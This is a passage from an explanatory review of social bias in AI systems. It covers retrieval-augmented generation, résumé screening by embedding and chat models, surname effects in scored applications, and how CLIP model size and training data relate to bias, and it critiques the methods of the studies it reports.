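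The following scores show the systems before any correction. Negative numbers again mean a liberal or male lean.

| Component or system | Political bias | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| First retrieved document | −0.12 | −0.80 |
| Llama 8B, no documents | −0.72 | −0.07 |
| Llama 8B, one document | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| Llama 8B, five documents | −0.25 | −0.66 |
| Mistral 7B, no documents | −0.225 | 0 |
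| Mistral 7B, one document | −0.32 | −0.78 |
| Mistral 7B, five documents | −0.365 | −0.495 |

Retrieval made Llama much less biased on politics, where the collection was balanced, and far more biased on gender, where most of the biographies were about men. With one retrieved document, Llama's gender score was the same as that of the documents. Here too the prompt told the model to answer from the context, so it may have picked the person described in the document.

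Mistral's score of 0 without documents is misleading because the model refused every gender question, and refusals count as neutral. With one document, it refused fewer than 1 percent of the questions and showed a strong male bias. These scores can't show whether retrieval exposed a bias that refusals had hidden or introduced one that the model did not have.

Zhao and colleagues' method, FARO, uses the weights to choose documents. It lowers a document's relevance score if placing it in a given position would push the predicted bias further from zero, and raises the score if the document would bring the bias closer to zero. FARO substantially reduced bias in most of their tests. Its target is an average bias between −0.1 and 0.1 across all questions, so any single answer can still rest on one-sided documents.

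### Retrieval from ordinary text

Kim's and Zhao's teams chose questions and documents with a clear lean. In ordinary use, many retrieved passages have little to do with any stereotype and may reduce the language model's bias. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found such a reduction. They gave Llama 3 8B five passages of about 250 words each, from either Wikipedia or a general web collection, and tested it on sentences where it could choose a stereotyped or an anti-stereotyped word.

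The model's overall bias score fell from 2.72 without retrieval to 2.33 with retrieval from Wikipedia and 2.31 with retrieval from web text. Bias fell in nine of the ten categories tested, including gender, race and religion, and rose only for socioeconomic status. The researchers suggest that varied context disrupts the model's stereotyped predictions.

The result reversed when Parihar and Cheng asked the model to reason step by step before answering. Bias was 2.77 without retrieval, 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with web text. They attribute the increase to the reasoning, but reasoning alone hardly changed the score. The increase appeared when the model both reasoned and read the passages, perhaps because it used details from them to justify a stereotype. They ran each experiment only once. They also did not measure the bias of the retrieved passages, so it is unclear whether the increase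 came from the passages themselves or from how the model reasoned about them.

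## Does association turn into unequal treatment of people?

Biased pictures and answers portray people unfairly, while biased screening software can deny someone an interview or a university place. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling by a federal judge in California that Workday must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software.

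Software can screen applicants in two main ways. An embedding model can rank résumés by their cosine similarity to a job description, or a chat model can read each application and give it a score or a yes-or-no answer. Ranking by similarity works like zero-shot retrieval, and *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models for hiring, calls the associations in the embeddings "an upstream input to every ranking decision". A chat model may give a name little or no weight when it judges an application.

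### Ranking résumés by similarity

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an encoder combined with cosine similarity as the core of modern systems for matching candidates to jobs. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models in this role, all built on the language model Mistral-7B: E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral.

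The test used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, including chief executives, accountants and schoolteachers. It worked as follows:

1. They put a name at the top of each résumé. The first name varied, and the last name was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American.
2. They calculated the cosine similarity between each résumé and each job description.
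3. They selected the closest 10 percent of résumés for each job description.
4. For each model and occupation, they used a chi-square test to check whether the groups were equally represented among the selected résumés.

The study used 120 first names. The main experiments used 80 of them, 20 each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Every group had the same résumés, so a model that ignored names would select the groups equally often. The table shows how often the tests found a significant preference.

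| Comparison | First group favored | Second group favored | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

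Each comparison used 27 tests, covering three models and nine occupations. The percentages in the first row can't come from 27 tests, so they may combine several cutoffs. Black men did worst by far. Neither comparison within a race accounts for the overall preference for male names.

These percentages are shares of tests, not of people. The 100 percent for White men means that they were significantly overrepresented relative to Black men in every test, but the gap in any one test could be small.

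The preferences did not match the makeup of each occupation. For example, female names had an advantage for engineering jobs, although women hold only 15 percent of those jobs in the United States. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models treat White and male as general defaults rather than applying stereotypes about particular jobs.

Another of their results casts doubt on that explanation. They had chosen White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of web text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used White names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 51.9 percent of tests and White names in 22.2 percent. The models may therefore favor common names more than they favor White names. Matching the names by frequency changes other things too, since rarer White names such as Wilbert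 and Bennie may suggest an older applicant.

A preference for common names would put many Black applicants at a disadvantage even without an association between Black names and unpleasant words, because White Americans more often have common names. The cause still matters a great deal to developers, because removing the association might leave the preference untouched.

### A different favorite in each model

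Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, repeated the test with four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. They designed their study after interviewing several companies that use language models for hiring. They had 1,700 résumés, 154 job postings and 100 first names for each of the same four groups. The results below come from the 525 résumés that a language model wrote.

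The favored group depended on the model. With Mistral's model, White men were the most selected group for 73 percent of postings and White women for 5 percent. With Cohere's, White women were the most selected group for 48 percent and Black men for 4 percent.

Seshadri and colleagues also show that the share of significant tests depends heavily on how much data goes into each test. On average, the selected résumés were significantly unbalanced for 3.7 percent of individual postings. When they pooled the postings for each occupation, the share rose to 30.7 percent, mainly because larger samples make small differences significant. Wilson and Caliskan's percentages depend on sample size in the same way.

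A second measure, exclusion, is closer to what an applicant experiences. When the researchers changed the race or gender suggested by the name on each of the top five résumés for a posting, an average of 46 percent of those résumés fell out of the top five.

Much of this is instability, since swapping a name for another from the same group had a similar effect. With Mistral's model, even replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73 percent of résumés out of the top five. If the fifth and sixth résumés have similarities of 0.701 and 0.700, almost any edit can reverse their order.

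With Mistral's model, changing a male name to a female one pushed a résumé out of the top five 63 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the opposite change. Instability alone would not consistently hurt one group, so this gap is evidence of an additional gender effect.

Neither study ran an association test such as WEAT on the embedding models and compared the scores with the rankings. The studies show that these models can rank identical applicants unequally, but they can't show that an association between a group and unpleasant words causes the unequal rankings.

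Removing names would not fully solve the problem. Wilson and Caliskan cite research showing that women more often use words like "cared" and "volunteered" in their résumés, while men more often use "repaired" and "competed". In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, adding activities and awards that suggested the person's background increased exclusion by 16 points when the change was from White to Black and by 3 points when it was from Black to White.

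### Chilean surnames and scored applications

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (August 2026) measured both association and decisions in eight chat models. It used ten elite, ten common and ten rare surnames from Chile, where earlier research on more than four million Santiago residents had found that high-status surnames cluster in elite neighborhoods. The rare surnames were included to check that the models responded to status and not just to unusual names.

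The study measured association by having each model divide 100 points among possible backgrounds, such as universities of different prestige, for a person with a given surname. The score is the average number of points that went to high-status universities and schools.

It measured decisions with 192 invented profiles of applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and a fixed formula used that evidence to calculate a correct score. The models scored the same profile with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name. Each model answered 1,032 prompts, giving 8,256 responses in total.

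Both columns of numbers in the table compare elite with common surnames. The decision effect is in standard deviations (SD) of the scores, and a positive number means elite surnames were favored.

| Model | Association (points) | Decision effect (SD) | Shown to be within ±0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 | Yes |
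| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 | No |

The association was significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. Elite surnames received more high-status points than rare surnames in all eight models, so the rarity of elite surnames doesn't explain the result.

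The last column reports an equivalence test. A small study can miss a real effect, so this one set a margin of 0.10 standard deviations in advance and tested whether the data ruled out a larger effect. Five models passed. The two GPT models did not pass because their estimates were too imprecise. Llama 4 Maverick slightly favored elite surnames (p = 0.04), though it had one of the weakest associations.

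An effect inside the margin could still matter where few people are selected. If scores follow a bell curve and a program admits the top 10 percent, an advantage of 0.10 standard deviations raises a group's admission rate to about 12 percent. The estimates for the five models are well below 0.10, ranging from −0.021 to 0.031.

Across the eight models, association and decision effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which includes both a strong positive correlation and a fairly strong negative one. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07 (p = 0.57).

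The small decision effects are better evidence than either correlation. If the models' surname effects are close to zero, the differences between models are mostly noise, which no association score could predict. The two GPT models account for about 70 percent of the variation in decision effects across models, but their estimates are the least precise.

Another part of the study let the models decline to guess a person's background. Gemini 3.6 Flash guessed for every elite surname and for none of the others, while four models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, always declined. When GPT-5.4 Mini had to answer, it gave elite surnames 41 more high-status points. Refusing to state a stereotype is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the association. Gemini stated the stereotype but did not favor elite applicants.

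The profiles were synthetic, and their evidence was unusually clear. Real applications are harder to compare, so a surname may matter more. One variant removed the explicit weights for each kind of evidence, and another moved the names into the file's metadata. Neither produced a difference between elite and common surnames that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Repeated runs and an English version were also planned, but were canceled after spending reached $7.10, above the preset limit of $6.75.

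### Associations that do predict decisions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They tested eight chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

Their association test gives the model a list of words and has it assign each one to one of two people or groups. For example, it might assign words about weddings and offices to Julia or Ben. The score is

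$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{Julia's wedding words}}{\text{all of Julia's words}} + \frac{\text{Ben's office words}}{\text{all of Ben's words}} - 1$$

The score is 1 when a model's word assignments match the stereotype perfectly and 0 when they show no pattern. If the model assigns six wedding words and one office word to Julia, and the reverse to Ben, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.71. Given eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, GPT-4 assigned all the pleasant ones to "white" and all the unpleasant ones to "black".

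In the decision test, a model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each a task. In one version, a Black child and a White child enter a drawing competition, and the model decides who should draw "painful" and who "joyful". In another, it recommends one candidate for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. Across all the models, the decisions followed stereotypes significantly more than half the time.

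To relate the two tests, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete both in a single prompt and fitted a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + 0.986 \times \text{association score}$$

Here p is the probability of a decision that disadvantages the marginalized group. A one-point increase in the association score multiplies the odds of such a decision by about 2.7. If the probability is 50 percent at a score of 0, it is about 73 percent at a score of 1.

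This link is much clearer than those in the older skeptical studies, partly because the researchers matched the content of the two tests. They acknowledge that this may make the decision test less realistic. Putting both tests in a single prompt is a bigger concern, because GPT-4 can see its earlier word assignments when it makes its decision and may be staying consistent with them. Running the tests in separate conversations would remove this influence.

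The results for names fit less well with the idea that associations simply carry over into decisions. Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4's association score for the words "black" and "white" was 0.998 in their main experiment, while its score for typically Black and White names was −0.003. GPT-4 had not linked Black names with unpleasant words, yet it tended to recommend people with those names for the lower-status job, and these hiring decisions showed some of the strongest racial bias. A test of associations with job status might have predicted the decisions better than a test of associations with pleasantness.

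The researchers also computed bias scores from embeddings. GPT-4's own embeddings are not public, so they used separate OpenAI embedding models. These scores predicted GPT-4's decisions less well than the prompted word test did. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* points out that the skeptical studies looked only at scores from embeddings and word probabilities. Tests based on a model's answers may be more useful because they also capture the effect of its later training.

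### Choosing between two students

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-MMBias*, examined ten models that read both images and text, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. They generated portraits of students who differed in race, gender, family income, health and hobbies, and used them in three tests:

- **Cognitive bias.** The model matches a student's portrait with labels that combine a group and a quality, and reports its confidence. The score shows whether it matches stereotyped pairs more readily than reversed ones.
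- **Affective bias.** The model sees a portrait and then an abstract gray image, and rates only the gray image as pleasant or unpleasant. The score shows whether the rating depends on who was in the portrait.
- **Decision bias.** The model sees two equally qualified students and recommends one for an opportunity such as a scholarship. It may refuse, which counts as neutral.

Li and colleagues then regressed decision bias on each of the other scores, with each combination of a model and a social attribute as one data point. Decision bias had an average correlation of about 0.73 with cognitive bias and about 0.00 with affective bias.

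A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation in decisions. The average of zero is harder to interpret, because strong positive and negative correlations in different groups of data would also average to zero. A zero average may also mean that the gray-image test mostly measures something else, since models with heavy safety training rated nearly everything as pleasant.

The cognitive and decision scores are based on the same portraits, which tends to raise the correlation between them. The decision prompt also encourages the model to judge by appearance, because its sample answer recommends Student A for a picture that "subtly conveys more proactive engagement". A system told to choose on qualifications, without such an example, might behave quite differently.

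Most of the models favored students from poorer families over richer ones, the reverse of the familiar bias, and healthy students over those in poor health. Some models with almost neutral association scores, such as GPT-5.2, still made biased choices.

The format of the application also made a large difference. GPT-4o's decisions deviated from an even racial split by 0.009 when applicants were described in writing and by 0.187 when they were shown in portraits. The second figure is roughly equivalent to one group winning 69 percent of the choices. Safety training that relies mainly on text may not carry over to photographs.

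### When a name or face can tip the decision

The studies differ in how much relevant evidence the model has. In the Chilean study, the profile determines the correct score, so a model can follow the evidence without using the surname. In the drawing competition, nothing about the children indicates who should draw "painful", and the two students in *Edu-MMBias* are equally qualified. When nothing else distinguishes the candidates, even a weak association can determine which one the model chooses.

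In a more direct comparison, *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested models that reason step by step on questions about two people from different groups. When the text did not contain the answer, the correct response was "unknown". The models were wrong at most 2.3 percent of the time, but 48 to 83 percent of their errors matched a stereotype. When the text did contain the answer, they were wrong 7 to 29 percent of the time, mostly because they answered "unknown". At most 4.4 percent of these errors matched a stereotype.

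The design of the questions explains part of this contrast. When the correct answer is "unknown", random errors will match the stereotype half the time, because only the two people are left to choose from. The lowest figure, 48 percent, is therefore close to chance and doesn't indicate bias, but 83 percent clearly does.

Evidence about a candidate does less to reduce bias when a system ranks by similarity. An embedding combines the name with the rest of the résumé, so the name affects the cosine similarity however strong the other evidence is. More text can dilute that effect. When Wilson and Caliskan cut the résumés down to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63 to 85 percent. The entire increase came from tests that favored women, so shortening the résumés made names matter more but did not simply strengthen the original bias.

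Comparing candidates also reveals more bias than judging them one at a time. Suppose two candidates are equally good, but a model scores them 80.1 and 80.0 because of their names. If the pass mark is 70, both pass. If only one can win, the first wins every time because of that 0.1-point difference.

Bai and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4. Bias fell but did not disappear when they replaced the choice between two people with a yes-or-no question about one. GPT-4 agreed that a female student should study science 91 percent of the time, and humanities 100 percent of the time. They report that it said yes for 90.3 percent of women and 89.5 percent of men on an existing test of single decisions. The Chilean study also had models score one profile at a time, which may be another reason its effects were so small.

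Training can change which group a model favors and by how much. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 chat models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. The model saw each application separately and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, approved applications with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. A field experiment with employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, none significantly favored White names and nine significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4 Mini had no significant gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favored women.

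Gao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for fairness first reversed the bias that models had learned from their pretraining data, and later brought it closer to zero. This is plausible, but they did not measure the models' associations or compare versions with and without that fine-tuning, and only one model represents 2023. If they are right, a pretrained association may not predict which group a chat model will favor. The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested were fine-tuned differently, to place matching texts close together, which did not specifically train them to ignore names.

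Comparing two groups can also miss an effect that names have on everyone. In the Chilean study, Qwen 3.7 Max scored profiles 2.7 points lower with elite surnames, 3.3 points lower with common ones and 5.8 points lower with rare ones than it scored the same profiles without names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports penalties of this kind in some chat models and bonuses in others. An employer who mixed named and anonymous applications could therefore treat people unequally even if the model treated every group of names alike.

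## Do larger models pass on more bias?

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues report that bias carries through more strongly in larger and better-performing models. This would be a worrying trend, since developers often replace small encoders with larger ones. But "larger models pass on more bias" can mean at least three things:

- Larger models hold stronger associations between groups and good or bad qualities.
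- Their results follow those associations more faithfully.
- They are less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

A larger model can give less biased answers than a smaller one while following its own associations about as closely. In prompting experiments by Mackraz and colleagues, for example, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B gave answers that matched their own associations to a similar degree. But when the prompt contained no examples, the 70B model's answers had roughly a third as much bias as the 8B model's.

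"Larger" is also ambiguous, since it can mean more parameters (a model's weights) or more training data. Developers usually increase both together, so a simple comparison of small and large models does not separate their effects.

### Two sizes of CLIP

The claim about faithfulness is based mainly on two models, CLIP-B-32 with about 150 million parameters and CLIP-L-14 with about 430 million. In the baseline that used pictures to retrieve words, the correlation (ρ) between intrinsic and extrinsic scores was 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.88 for the larger. When the queries were White women's faces, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.88. The study's third model, BLIP-2, has a different design, so it can't be used as a third data point on size.

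Two models are too few to establish a trend, and CLIP-B-32 and CLIP-L-14 differ in more than size. Each model divides a picture into squares, and the number in its name is the width of each square in pixels. CLIP-B-32 divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 49 squares and CLIP-L-14 divides it into 256, so the larger model also processes pictures in finer detail.

The baseline compares no social groups, so a high ρ there indicates a good model. Since ρ rose by 0.08 in the baseline and by 0.10 for White women, most of the increase for White women may reflect a general improvement in how consistently the model represents pleasantness. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues accept that stronger propagation helps in the baseline tasks but argue that it also raises the risk of reproducing bias in tasks that compare social groups.

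Less noisy scores could produce the same increase even if the underlying link between the two kinds of bias had not changed. The earlier formula for how random error weakens a correlation shows how. As an illustration, suppose the true correlation is 0.95 in both models, and that both scores have a reliability of 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger one:

$$0.95 \times \sqrt{0.85 \times 0.85} \approx 0.81 \qquad\qquad 0.95 \times \sqrt{0.93 \times 0.93} \approx 0.88$$

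These reliabilities are hypothetical. The formula also assumes independent errors, which may not hold here because both scores use the same embedding of the same picture.

Researchers could check this by computing each image's SC-EAT score twice, with two different sets of pleasant and unpleasant words, and measuring how well the two scores agree in each model. If the larger model still had a higher ρ after correction for the scores' reliability, that would strengthen the case that it passes on bias more faithfully. Greater faithfulness would also make intrinsic tests more useful as warnings of biased results.

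### No clear effect of size across 131 models

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues cite the study of 131 CLIP models by Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (the two papers share three authors) to support the idea that bias grows with scale, but that study did not find this. Earlier in the retrieval paper, they correctly report its finding that the choice of training data predicts intrinsic bias better than model size or dataset size does.

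The 131 models have between 102 million and 5 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on 26 datasets of 12 million to 5 billion image-text pairs. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues fitted a regression to all 3,406 test results. In simplified form, it is

$$d = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{parameters}) + \beta_2\,(\text{architecture}) + \beta_3\,(\text{dataset family}) + \beta_4 \log(\text{dataset size}) + \text{test effects}$$

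Here d is the effect size, which is positive when the model's association is in the same direction as people's. The coefficient β₁ measures how d changes with the number of parameters among models with the same architecture and the same kind and amount of data. The test effects let the average bias and the influence of size differ between kinds of test.

The number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the architecture had no significant effect, but the dataset family did. The table shows how much higher d was for each family than for models trained on Conceptual 12M, a small dataset whose creators replaced people's names with a generic word for "person".

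| Dataset family | Increase in d |
|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 |
| Merged-2B | 0.396 |
| WebLI | 0.387 |
| DataComp | 0.360 |
| OpenAI's dataset | 0.351 |
| LAION | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 |

A data filtering network (DFN) is a neural network trained to pick out high-quality pairs from a large web collection. Models trained on these pairs are more accurate. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues suggest that such filters increase bias because their designers did not consider how the selected pairs portray different groups.

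This is good evidence that larger CLIP models aren't automatically more biased, since the largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. The evidence on dataset size is weaker because dataset size and family overlap. The two families with the least bias, Conceptual 12M and YFCC-15M, were also trained on some of the smallest datasets. The regression counts any effect of dataset size that a family's models share as an effect of family, so it could easily miss a pattern in which associations grow stronger between 12 million and 400 million image-text pairs and then level off.

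The coefficients also reflect associations unrelated to social groups, because eight of the 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. A model that has learned little will have weak associations of every kind, so part of DFN's high coefficient may reflect better general learning.

The effect of filtering is less clear than the DFN result suggests. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes CommonPool as a set of unfiltered pools and DataComp as filtered selections from them, yet CommonPool has the slightly higher coefficient. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues count versions of both as filtered, so the comparison can't establish how filtering affects bias, but it gives no evidence that filtering always adds bias.

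### Do more accurate models have more bias?

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues also correlated d with accuracy on 35 image tasks. They conclude that developers who optimize for performance may unintentionally amplify biases. Most of the support comes from tests that don't involve people. The correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.69 for flowers and insects, depending on whether the test used images, text or both, and from 0.71 to 0.82 for instruments and weapons.

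The only positive correlation listed for a social group was for race, in tests that used images alone (0.35). Most of the other correlations for race and age were not significant. Two correlations for gender were negative, at −0.51 when the tests compared photographs of people with words and −0.27 when they used text alone.

A negative correlation for gender means that more accurate models associate women with pleasantness less strongly, relative to men. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues see this as a growing positive association with men that could reinforce stereotypes. However, the average model favored women in both kinds of test, so a moderate fall in d would bring it closer to treating the two groups equally. The correlation doesn't show whether the most accurate models still favor women, treat the groups equally or favor men.

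### From 400 million to 2 billion training pairs

Earlier findings on dataset size are mixed. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues report that Berg and colleagues found less gender bias in models with larger training datasets, but compared only nine CLIP models. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) found that a larger dataset made racial bias much worse.

One study compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, which has 2.32 billion images paired with English captions. It sampled 100,000 captions at random from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets. A program that detects hateful, targeted or aggressive language flagged 0.298 percent of the captions from the smaller dataset and 0.344 percent of those from the larger one. The averages differ by about 15 percent, or roughly five captions in every 10,000, but the study reports a more cautious increase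 of about 12 percent to allow for sampling error.

They then tested models with the same architecture, ViT-L-14, trained on different data. Each model matched each of the 597 portraits in the Chicago Face Database to one of eight labels. One was "human being", four were animal terms such as "gorilla", and the other three were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

| Training data | All faces labeled "human being" | Black women labeled "criminal" | Black men labeled "criminal" |
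|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 13.4% | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 21.2% | 14.0% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 41.3% | 77.4% |

ImageNet accuracy rose from 73.9 to 75.4 percent with the larger LAION dataset, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen a small improvement.

The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because seven of the eight labels are offensive and few people would caption a portrait "a photo of a human being". The share of all faces given an offensive label rose from about 81 to 91 percent, far less than the rise in "criminal" for Black men. For many of those men, the label probably changed from one offensive term to another, such as from "suspicious person" to "criminal". Even so, the change was especially large for Black men, and all the models were tested with the same set of labels.

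It is less certain that the amount of data caused the change. LAION's creators kept an image-caption pair only if its cosine similarity, computed with an existing CLIP model, met a threshold, which they lowered from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues mention the lower threshold as a possible reason for the extra hateful text. The model with the larger dataset was also trained for longer, processing about 32 billion pairs, counting repeats, compared with about 13 billion for the other.

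### The reverse result in smaller models

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, repeated the test with smaller models and found the opposite effect. The table shows the share of Black men labeled "criminal". The ViT-L-14 figures come from the 2023 paper.

| Architecture | Parameters | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 99.5% | 79.6% |
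| ViT-B-16 | 150 million | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 14.0% | 77.4% |

The results for Latino men were similar. The share labeled "criminal" fell from 98.1 to 51.0 percent in ViT-B-32 but rose by 69 percentage points in ViT-L-14.

The table also shows that the effect of model size depends on the data, so a comparison using only one dataset would be misleading. With LAION-400M, the large model labeled far fewer Black men "criminal" than either small model did. With LAION-2B-en, it labeled about as many as one small model and far more than the other.

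The 14 models in the audit by Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues are saved versions of only five architectures. ViT-L-14 is the only large architecture, and only four of the 14 versions were trained on the larger dataset. The finding that more data harms larger models therefore rests on a single architecture. With more data, the label "human being" became less common in the 2023 paper but more common for every group in the 2024 paper. The smaller models may explain the later result.

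Bias can also fall when measured as a difference between groups but rise when measured as a ratio. In ViT-B-16, more data reduced the share of both Black and White men labeled "criminal", with the share of White men falling from 62.6 to 26.9 percent. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 26 to 23 percentage points, but Black men went from 1.4 times as likely as White men to get the label to 1.8 times as likely.

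With more data, models may also learn subtler stereotypes. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, compared 43 CLIP models with people's first impressions of faces. Only models trained on the largest dataset matched people's impressions of traits that a photograph can't show, such as trustworthiness. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 131-model study, which tested broad associations with pleasantness. A model might learn those from a fairly small dataset but need much more data to learn what kind of face people consider trustworthy.

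### Crossing model size with data source

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared two sizes of model trained on OpenAI's data and on the two LAION datasets. They used face photographs from FairFace and photographs of people in everyday scenes from PATA. As in their multilingual audit, skew is the gap between two groups' rates divided by the smaller rate.

The table shows skew for crime-related labels.

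| Model and training data | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, OpenAI 400M | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| Large, OpenAI 400M | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| Small, LAION-400M | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| Large, LAION-400M | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| Small, LAION-2B | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| Large, LAION-2B | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

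For gender, the effect of model size depended on the training data. On both sets of photographs, the larger model had much less skew when trained on OpenAI's data and more skew when trained on LAION-400M. For race, the larger model had more skew in five of the six comparisons.

The racial result is some of the better evidence that larger encoders give more biased results, though it has limits. A ratio can rise just because a label becomes rare, and with LAION data the large models gave crime labels to 3 percent of FairFace faces, compared with 5 or 6 percent for the small ones. On PATA, though, the rates were the same for both sizes and racial skew still rose sharply. The pattern was weaker for other captions. Racial skew rose with size in four of six comparisons for captions about warmth. For captions about agency (how capable and assertive someone seems), it rose in two, fell in two and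 stayed the same in two. Size may also not be the only cause, because the large model divides pictures into smaller squares, as in the retrieval study, and here it also used higher-resolution images.

Across all the captions, skew rose in 14 comparisons between the two LAION datasets and fell in 10, so the paper's summary overstates the effect when it says that more data further increased bias in the LAION models. For crime labels, the table shows that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION at 400 million pairs raised gender skew in three of four comparisons and lowered racial skew in three of four. The abstract instead says that this replacement reduced gender skew and increased racial skew.

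A correction can also affect small and large models differently, so testing it on one may not predict its effect on the other. Al Sahili and colleagues applied a form of projection to the text embeddings of the two models trained on OpenAI's data. On FairFace, the correction reduced the small model's gender skew for crime labels from 1.19 to 0.11 but raised its racial skew from 1.81 to 2.95. In the large model, it raised gender skew from 0.23 to 1.09 and reduced racial skew from 5.28 to 0.98. It also increased the share of faces given crime labels, from 8 to 28 percent in the small model and from 13 to 30 percent in the large one.

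### Accuracy for the group with the worst results

Sarridis and colleagues asked whether larger models make fewer mistakes on the groups they handle worst. They tested 194 public image-text models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. For each model, they divided the test pictures into groups, calculated the accuracy for each group and kept the lowest figure, the worst-group accuracy. A model that is right for 95, 93, 90 and 70 percent of the pictures in four groups has a worst-group accuracy of 70 percent.

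Only one of the two bias benchmarks concerns people. In CelebA, the model decides whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the four groups are women and men with and without blond hair. Models usually do worst on blond men, the rarest group. The other benchmark, UrbanCars, tests whether a model can recognize a type of car when the background and a nearby object are misleading, such as a country vehicle on a city street.

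The table's first two rows are Spearman correlations (ρ) across all 194 models. The last row is the average change when only model size increases.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with training data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model | +2.63 points | −0.56 points | −4.22 points |

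Across all the models, larger ones did better for the worst-off group in CelebA. But larger models often have better training data too. Within 11 sets of models that differed only in size, the larger model had higher worst-group accuracy in 10 of 26 comparisons and lower accuracy in the other 16.

The average fall of 0.56 points is tiny compared with the individual changes, which ranged from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 8.7. The comparisons also overlap, since a set with four model sizes yields six comparisons. Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each set gives three rises and eight falls, with an average change of about −0.6 points. Size alone therefore seems to have little effect on the results for blond men. The larger loss of 4.22 points that the paper emphasizes is for cars.

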